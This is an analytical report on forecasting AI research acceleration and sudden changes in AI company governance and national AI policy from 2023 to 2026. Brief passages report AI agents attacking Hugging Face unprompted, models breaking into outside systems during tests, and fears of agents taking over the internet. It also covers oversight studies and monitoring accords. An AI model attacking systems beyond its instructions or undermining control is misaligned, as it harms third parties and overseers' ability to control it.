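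Outsiders can try to work around the missing data by tracking revenue, for example. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. The combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

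*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly argued that releasing such a model would help competitors, or that scarce compute would be better used for the company's own research. Those who disagreed mainly cited companies' need for revenue. One startup founder noted that AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need sales growth to show investors.

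A longer gap between a model's internal use and its release would be a warning sign, but it can have other causes. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and a shortage of chips could also delay a release. Outsiders can measure the gap only if the company discloses the dates, which it usually does after the release.

### Which milestones do researchers expect?

Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path. At first AI makes people faster while they still check everything, then it handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally it runs the whole research cycle. Four of them suggested tracking AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete without help, from software tasks of one or two hours in 2025 to research projects of 40 hours or more. Expectations for what follows the last stage varied, and academics were generally more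 doubtful than company researchers that progress would become explosive.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, the stages help interpret METR's findings. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI to speed up their own work, but they also told METR about "signs of life", early indications that AI might soon make important contributions by itself. If this is right, the pace doubled before research had reached the final stage, a possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in February.

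### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

The pace of AI progress could double and then stop rising. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli works out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or people, a scenario known as a software-driven intelligence explosion. He distinguishes between progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and progress in efficiency, which is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

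Neither greater efficiency nor the ability to do more kinds of task is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of task, the tasks left to people limit total output. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, then even with unlimited compute, total output can't exceed about six times what the people would achieve without AI. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. But if AI can do more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so output may never come near that ceiling.

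Each kind of progress has a rate of return:

efficiency return = *λη*/*β*,

capability return = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*).

*η* is how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and *μ* is how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. *β* is how fast new ideas get harder to find. *λ* is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and *σ* is how easily output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. The acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1. With an efficiency return of 1.07, the supply of automated research labour grows 2.1-fold each time cumulative research effort doubles, which is more than enough for the next doubling. With a return of 0.9, it grows only 1.9-fold, and progress gradually slows.

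Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, based on figures from earlier research, was 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

The 49% is more a measure of uncertainty than a forecast. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Better data on it would therefore be more useful than another survey or count of code, and companies are best placed to provide that data. The estimates of algorithmic progress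 that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might have helped.

### Will something else hold it back?

The most obvious bottleneck is compute for experiments. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments can produce nothing useful. Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute that trains models or tests ideas, and this omission may make the 49% too high. The model also assumes that companies acquire no more chips or staff, which makes a self-sustaining explosion harder to reach than continued acceleration would be in a growing industry.

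Better judgement could ease the shortage. If TasteVal's figures hold in real research, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would get the same result on the same chip in less than half the time. This would help more with a long series of small experiments than with an idea that researchers can test only in a very large training run. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test any ideas of that kind.

Another argument is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can gain only once from removing duplicated text from their training data, or from finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Cotra accepts this and concludes that the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The reply is that each better model provides more help. Cotra writes that if the gains do compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within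 a year. The extrapolation does not allow for limits that researchers have not yet met, and a limit that barely matters at twice the old pace could matter a great deal at ten times.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence against an early plateau, because METR saw internal data that the critics have not. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell which limits METR considered or how close any of them were. Expectations have also recently been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

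If compute or a shortage of good ideas becomes the limit, researchers will report ever larger speed-ups in their own work while the capability index grows no faster than before. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research is strengthening, the index should also grow faster, one or two generations of models later. Anthropic already records both the reported speed-ups and the index, and could publish them side by side without revealing how it trains its models.

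## What comes before sudden changes in how AI companies govern themselves?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, its obligations depended on a safety policy it had rewritten less than nine months earlier. The old policy would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and to do so at an earlier stage of automation. Under the February rewrite, the company was only expected to pursue goals from a published plan, and it could miss those goals without breaking a commitment. A company can change such rules overnight, so any warning has to come from the people who make them, the contracts they signed and the documents they publish.

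### OpenAI's board, November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive whatever the investors wanted. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, found out shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and by the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Altman had his job back by the middle of the week, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

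The main public sign was the size of the board. Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023 and OpenAI replaced none of them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. Outsiders could see that the board had shrunk but had little reason to think it mattered. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, testified two years later that he had been considering the removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Another of the four, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. The paper was public, but few people knew that Altman had objected to it.

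An outsider therefore had at most strategic warning, from knowing that the board had the power to remove Altman and that a small majority could use it. Altman's return was easier to foresee. Once 500 people had signed the letter on Monday morning, anyone could see that the company might soon have almost no staff, but by then his return was less than two days away.

### OpenAI's new structure, 2024–25

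OpenAI's next big change came with more than a year's notice. In September 2024 Reuters reported that the company planned to free its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control. A week later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years. A second deal, in March 2025, let the Japanese investor SoftBank cut the total investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Anyone who read about these terms knew roughly when the change would come and how much money a delay could put at risk.

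They would still have been wrong about its form. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, to keep the nonprofit in charge. Less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that, after talks with both offices, it had decided the nonprofit would keep control. The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the commercial company's board.

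### Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also turned some of the stricter safeguards, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to publish a report on its risks every three to six months.

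Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing how it governs itself: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead.

Outsiders could have seen much of this coming. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024, sixteen months before the rewrite, a footnote in the second version widened this exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. The next month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level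 so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it declared the standard in force.

Another sign was that the promises were becoming hard to keep. In 2024 RAND had called its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible", and Anthropic later quoted this to defend the rewrite. Anyone comparing what the policy might soon require with what any company could do would have expected either a pause or a rule change, and commercial pressure made a rule change much more likely.

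The last signs before the rewrite were weaker. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying the world was "in peril". Eight days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted to a struggle between safety and commercial pressure. Both look like warnings in hindsight, but neither mentioned the policy, and Amodei could have said the same at any time.

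People also disagreed about how much had changed. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund answer that the exception had made every commitment conditional in principle, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they add that the company let people believe the promise was binding. People who had read the footnote were less surprised than people who had relied on the company's reputation.

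### The calls for a slowdown, September 2026

The September 2026 statements look sudden if one starts with the day they appeared, and less so if one starts in June.

| Date in 2026 | Public event | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei publishes an essay on how slowly politics responds to AI | He wants governments to act faster, as he has said before |
| 28 July | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies sign a letter about slowing development | Senior people at rival companies want the option of slowing down together |
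| 26 August | METR publishes an investigation of the summer's most serious security incident | Company leaders will have to explain how they will prevent another |
| 8–9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning, and a senior colleague agrees with him | At least one senior employee thinks it safe to criticise the company openly |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and three rivals endorse the idea | The leaders share an aim but have no timetable |

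Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was more specific. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and explained that every company was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One Google researcher noted beside her signature that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down. So two of the four leaders who spoke in September had made their views known by July.

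That same summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Other companies, including Anthropic, also had similar but less severe incidents during security tests.

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on the social network X, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research (how to make AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

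Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He didn't cite the letter or Coxon as a reason, though he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter. The essay contained a three-step plan. A company is unlikely to settle such a plan in four days, so Coxon's resignation probably came too late to cause it.

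Amodei's September essay was consistent with the February rewrite. It committed Anthropic to take only the first step alone, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step, limits on the pace of progress, required other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third required agreements with authoritarian governments. In February, Anthropic had used the same argument to justify dropping its promise to pause, saying that one company should not slow down alone while others race ahead. Williams and Freund had pointed out in their review of the rewrite that by this logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anyone who accepted their point had a reason to expect something like the September essay, though not to expect it in September.

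Nothing public showed beforehand that the rivals would agree so quickly. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Altman's and Musk's support for the call the same day. Musk's record is a reason for caution, because he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI.

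### What did the companies do afterwards?

On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This change in conduct was smaller than it looks, because METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports and had started its study of research acceleration there a month before the essay.

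OpenAI took longer and did less. Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other research organisations. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them, under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another group would spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

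Safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and did not mention the September pledge. When a company cites only the weaker of two promises, it may be abandoning the stronger one. However, Apollo Research won the right to describe the limits on its work, so the public may learn how much access it had.

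Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether development slowed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled covers October, after the essay, but is far too imprecise to show a change over a few weeks. The commercial incentives had not changed. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would slow down only if it were sure the others would not take advantage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which could be costly, but a company can postpone a share sale without training its models any more slowly.

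In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules to pace development in general. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed law but objected that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by staying at the front. So far the September statements have led to more outside scrutiny but no verified slowdown.

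### How often did each sign come true?

The table includes some smaller rule changes as well as the four larger ones, because otherwise several types of warning sign would have almost no track record.

| Sign | What followed | Lead time | When no matching change followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation with a public warning | Anthropic's rewrite; the September 2026 statements | 15 days; 4 days | OpenAI, on at least four occasions from 2024 to 2026 |
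| Open letter | Altman's return; the nonprofit's keeping control of OpenAI; the September 2026 statements | 2 days; under 2 weeks; 6½ weeks | The 2023 pause letter, the 2024 "right to warn" letter, a 2025 statement against superintelligence |
| Edit to a published policy | Anthropic's rewrite | 16 months; 9 months | Most other edits |
| Change in the board | Altman's dismissal | 4 to 8 months | OpenAI's new directors in 2024 and early 2025 |
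| Investment terms | OpenAI's restructuring | 13 months | No clear case |
| Securities filing | Anthropic's statement that it had met its research threshold | About a week | Too few filings to tell |
| Whistleblower disclosure | OpenAI's dropping of restrictive exit contracts in 2024 | Under a week | A complaint to the US securities regulator two months later |

The earliest warning signs are documents that place binding obligations on the company or change its existing ones. Staff usually speak out close to the time of the change, either because they have learned it is coming or because the same events have upset both them and their managers.

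### Resignations

Departures of safety staff get a lot of attention, and a count by quarter helps estimate how much they reveal. The period from the start of 2023 to September 2026 has 15 quarters, which gives 30 company-quarters for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Five of these contain one of the four larger changes, since September 2026 counts for both companies. In two of the five, a prominent resignation from Anthropic with a public warning, Sharma's in one and Coxon's in the other, came shortly before the change.

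Such resignations also happened at OpenAI in four of the 25 quiet quarters. Jan Leike left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage left that October, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other company was ready for AGI. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left and was terrified by the pace of development, and Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising. The hit rate is 2/5, or 40%, and the false alarm rate is 4/25, or 16%. A resignation would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise the chance of a sudden change that quarter from 17% to 33%.

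These figures depend heavily on a few decisions about what to count. If OpenAI's restructuring dates from the plan it published in December 2024, Brundage's departure becomes a hit and the ratio doubles to 5. But newspapers had reported that plan before he left, so readers would have learned little from his resignation. If the September 2026 statements don't count as a break because they were only words, the ratio falls to 1.8. The list probably leaves out forgotten resignations that no break followed, so the actual rate of false alarms may be higher.

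The reasons people give for resigning may be more useful than the fact that they resigned. Leike said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that companies "under pressure to race" have to cut corners, and he gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that the company was about to change course. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, because he would not sign an agreement never to criticise the company.

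His case led to a change through a journalist's reporting. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI could take back the shares of former employees who refused to sign such agreements, and within a week the company released them from the restriction. A disclosure backed by documents the company can't dispute seems to bring change faster than a general warning, but it gives outsiders almost no time to prepare. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator about similar contracts, but no sudden change followed.

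### Do staff letters reveal hidden agreement?

If Kuran is right that people hide their views until they see how many others share them, a staff letter should matter most when it shows that more people share a view than expected. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July 2026 letter, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

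The letter of November 2023 comes closest to what the theory predicts. The number of names grew from about 500 to more than 700 within a day, and each new name made signing safer. Everyone could also see that about 95% of the staff had signed, and so that the board had almost no support. But the signatures are not a reliable measure of private opinion. The dispute threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, and some staff later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign. Kuran's theory also implies that once nearly everybody has taken a side, the few who disagree have a reason to pretend to agree.

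The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies not to punish staff for criticising them over risks. Only 13 people signed, six of them anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Such a short list could mean that few colleagues agreed or that agreeing openly was dangerous, and nobody could tell which. No company adopted all of the letter's principles. That October, Anthropic promised not to use its contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns, which was a useful change but not a sharp one.

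Two years later more than a thousand people signed a letter about slowing AI development. Kuran would look for a fall in the risk of speaking openly, and both the letter and Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon suggest one. But Amodei and other senior figures had signed too. An Anthropic employee who signed alongside the chief executive took little risk, and some may have signed to please their managers. The number of signatures therefore cannot show what staff would say if their leaders disagreed with the letter. Readers also do not know how many people at each company saw the letter and declined to sign, so they cannot tell what share of those who saw it signed.

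The July letter probably mattered because it showed leaders that their counterparts at rival companies were also willing to slow down together. This fits Kuran's theory better than the idea that employees forced their managers to act. The evidence is not conclusive, since the Hugging Face attack happened over the same months and would also have made all of the leaders more willing to slow down.

The letters that were not followed by change had less power behind them. More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company agreed. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time, because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models during a pause. The October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence drew far more signatures but changed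 no company's rules. By contrast, the staff who signed in November 2023 could leave, the officials who received the April 2025 letter could block a restructuring, and some of the people who signed in July 2026 ran the companies concerned. With only six letters, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it suggests that what the signatories or recipients can do is a better warning sign than the number of signatures.

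### Policies, boards and filings

Published policies give more notice than letters, but only to someone who reads what changed in each revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists three revisions between the first version and the rewrite. A reader who treated every revision as a warning would have had three correct warnings of the rewrite, if early ones count, and then several more soon afterward, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect only 19 weeks after version 3.0. Companies often revise such documents just to correct or clarify them.

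The revisions that gave real warning made a promise depend on what competitors did, or weakened a requirement shortly before it came due. An observer could look for these two features in any company's policy, but nobody has checked how often they appear without a sudden change afterward. OpenAI's April 2025 clause may have been a false alarm, since it did not by itself lead to a sudden rewrite of the company's framework.

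Board changes have been poor warning signs. OpenAI appointed new directors in March, June and August 2024 and in January 2025, and none of these appointments was a useful warning of sudden change. The shrinking of its board in 2023 was different because it changed how many votes a decision needed. An outsider could have worked that out in July, but could not have told whether a smaller board made Altman's dismissal more or less likely without knowing what the directors thought of him.

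Investment terms were the best sign of OpenAI's restructuring because they meant delay would cost money. Such terms are hard to find, since private companies do not have to publish them, and journalists learned of OpenAI's through leaks or from an investor. This is also only one clear success, and companies may miss other contract deadlines because investors can agree to extend them.

Securities filings could make this kind of information easier to get, though they played no part in the sudden changes of 2023 to early 2026, when neither company had public shareholders. A company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits, so Anthropic's early November warning to investors about its research threshold was more credible than an interview would have been. But filings also list many things that might go wrong, mostly to protect the company in court, and most of them never happen. A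 sentence added since the last filing is therefore more informative than one that has been there from the start.

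## What comes before sudden changes in national AI policy?

Governments usually have to win elections, publish drafts or hold votes before they change policy, so their changes should be easier to anticipate than those of companies, which can rewrite their rules in private. For example, Donald Trump said during his 2024 campaign that he would repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. But national policy can also change with little notice. In May 2026, the White House called off the signing of a new AI order about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington to attend, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

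### Two theories of policy change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out their theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most policies to small groups of specialists who broadly agree, and policy changes little for years. When something draws wider attention to an issue, newcomers argue about what the issue is, and the rules can change a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones later found the same pattern in US federal budgets. Most categories of spending barely change from year to year and a few grow or shrink enormously, so a forecast of no change is usually right but occasionally very wrong. Moderate changes are rarer than a bell curve would imply.

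John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three conditions that must coincide. Officials must see a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and there must be a political opening, such as an election or a shift in the public mood. The opening may last only weeks, so governments tend to choose from proposals that already exist.

An observer who follows Baumgartner and Jones would track how much attention AI gets and whether new officials are taking charge of it. One who follows Kingdon would list finished proposals and upcoming political openings. Neither theory predicts when change will happen, and Kingdon's conditions are easier to recognise afterwards. In June 2026 American officials were alarmed about AI and hacking, and they had proposals to choose from. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two from the same week,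 a federal framework written by OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Four months later Washington adopted a voluntary pledge instead. Kingdon's supporters could say that there was no political opening, but to forecast the outcome they would have needed a way to tell that in June.

### How much notice did governments give?

| Change | Early public sign | Notice | How foreseeable |
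|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI, July 2023 | Official draft in April | 3 months | That rules were coming, but not how much milder they would be |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump's promise in December 2023 | 13 months | Fully, once he had won the election |
| US ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, April 2025 | Press reports in January that officials were considering it | About 10 weeks | As a possibility only |
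| End of the H20 ban, July 2025 | Meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive | 4 days | Hardly at all |
| Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Protest by 40 state attorneys general in May | About 6 weeks | The resistance, but not the size of the defeat |
| European proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, November 2025 | Late technical standards, reported in April | 7 months | Well, despite an official denial |
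| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Leaked draft in November | 3 weeks | Well |

The repeal was the easiest to foresee because Trump had promised it at a rally, his party had put it in its platform, and a president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval. The main uncertainty was whether he would win the election. Someone who gave him a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of keeping the promise should have put the chance of repeal at about 48% in October 2024 and at 95% after the vote. The repeal also changed less than the announcement suggested. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers, and the government's AI Safety Institute continued testing models after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

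The chip decisions were much harder to predict. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200. Yet *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the licensed chips were still not selling in September 2026. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying American chips, so anyone watching only Washington would have wrongly expected sales.

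Congress gave more notice than the president did. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. State officials of both parties protested, several Republican senators objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House then pursued the same aim through an executive order against state AI laws. A draft leaked on 19 November, and Trump signed a version on 11 December.

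But a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, and by July 2026 the states' power to regulate AI had changed much less than the announcements suggested. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury reported that June, but states including New York and California had continued to pass AI laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still only a proposal.

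In Europe, the best sign that the European Commission would propose delaying part of the AI Act was that companies would soon have to follow rules whose details were unfinished. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The standards bodies admitted in April 2025 that the technical standards would be late, and in June the commissioner in charge would not rule out a postponement. When the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a pause in July, a Commission spokesman said there would be none. In November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, which the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve. The late standards were a more reliable sign than the denial, just as the unmet security requirements were before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy.

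China's internet regulator published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and invited comments. The draft would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true and accurate. Chinese companies and academics objected, and in July the regulator and six other government bodies issued milder rules, which required companies to take steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. An observer could have expected some softening once agencies responsible for economic growth became involved, but outsiders saw little of that negotiation.

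### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 drew in people who had not dealt with AI before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model's hacking ability, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The request was modest because leading companies already had CAISI test their models, as Axios noted in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

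By 20 May, almost every sign suggested that Trump would sign the executive order the next day. The White House had sent invitations, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and the seven-page draft was circulating among officials and selected companies, according to PPC Land (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. On the morning of the ceremony, he called Trump to object. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made similar calls. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

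Twelve days later he signed a version without a ceremony. It gave the government 30 days to review a model, and the shorter limit meant reviewers would have fewer models to handle at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under review at once with a 90-day limit and about two with a 30-day limit.

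On 20 May, an observer could have had good reasons to be 95% sure that Trump would sign the order the next day, but he didn't. The same evidence was a better guide to what would happen within a month, because Bessent's side of the administration still wanted an order and nobody had withdrawn Mythos or made it less capable.

In May, the government was already more involved than its official policy suggested. According to Kahn, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which amounted to ad hoc licensing of one model.

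### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Pressure on the White House grew over the summer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and company leaders called for slower development. Voters were worried about AI ahead of the November midterm elections, and people in both parties opposed new data centres. On 28 September, Gold (2026) listed the weekend's alarming headlines in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, but predicted that the executives visiting Washington that week were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". The next day Trump hosted the executives at lunch, and he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

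Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September (Wang, 2026, *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*). According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea for the accord, and he circulated a draft before the lunch while Huang gathered support. Nobody could have had more than five days' tactical warning, and only the people who had seen the draft knew what it contained before the event.

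The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors each advanced model during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure it does not break into other systems.
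- **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". Most of the content was familiar. Internal controls and outside audits were already in state and federal draft rules, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and several of the companies were already doing some of what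 they promised. Kingdon's theory fits this part well, because Zuckerberg turned existing ideas into a text the White House would accept just when it needed one.

### The December deadlines

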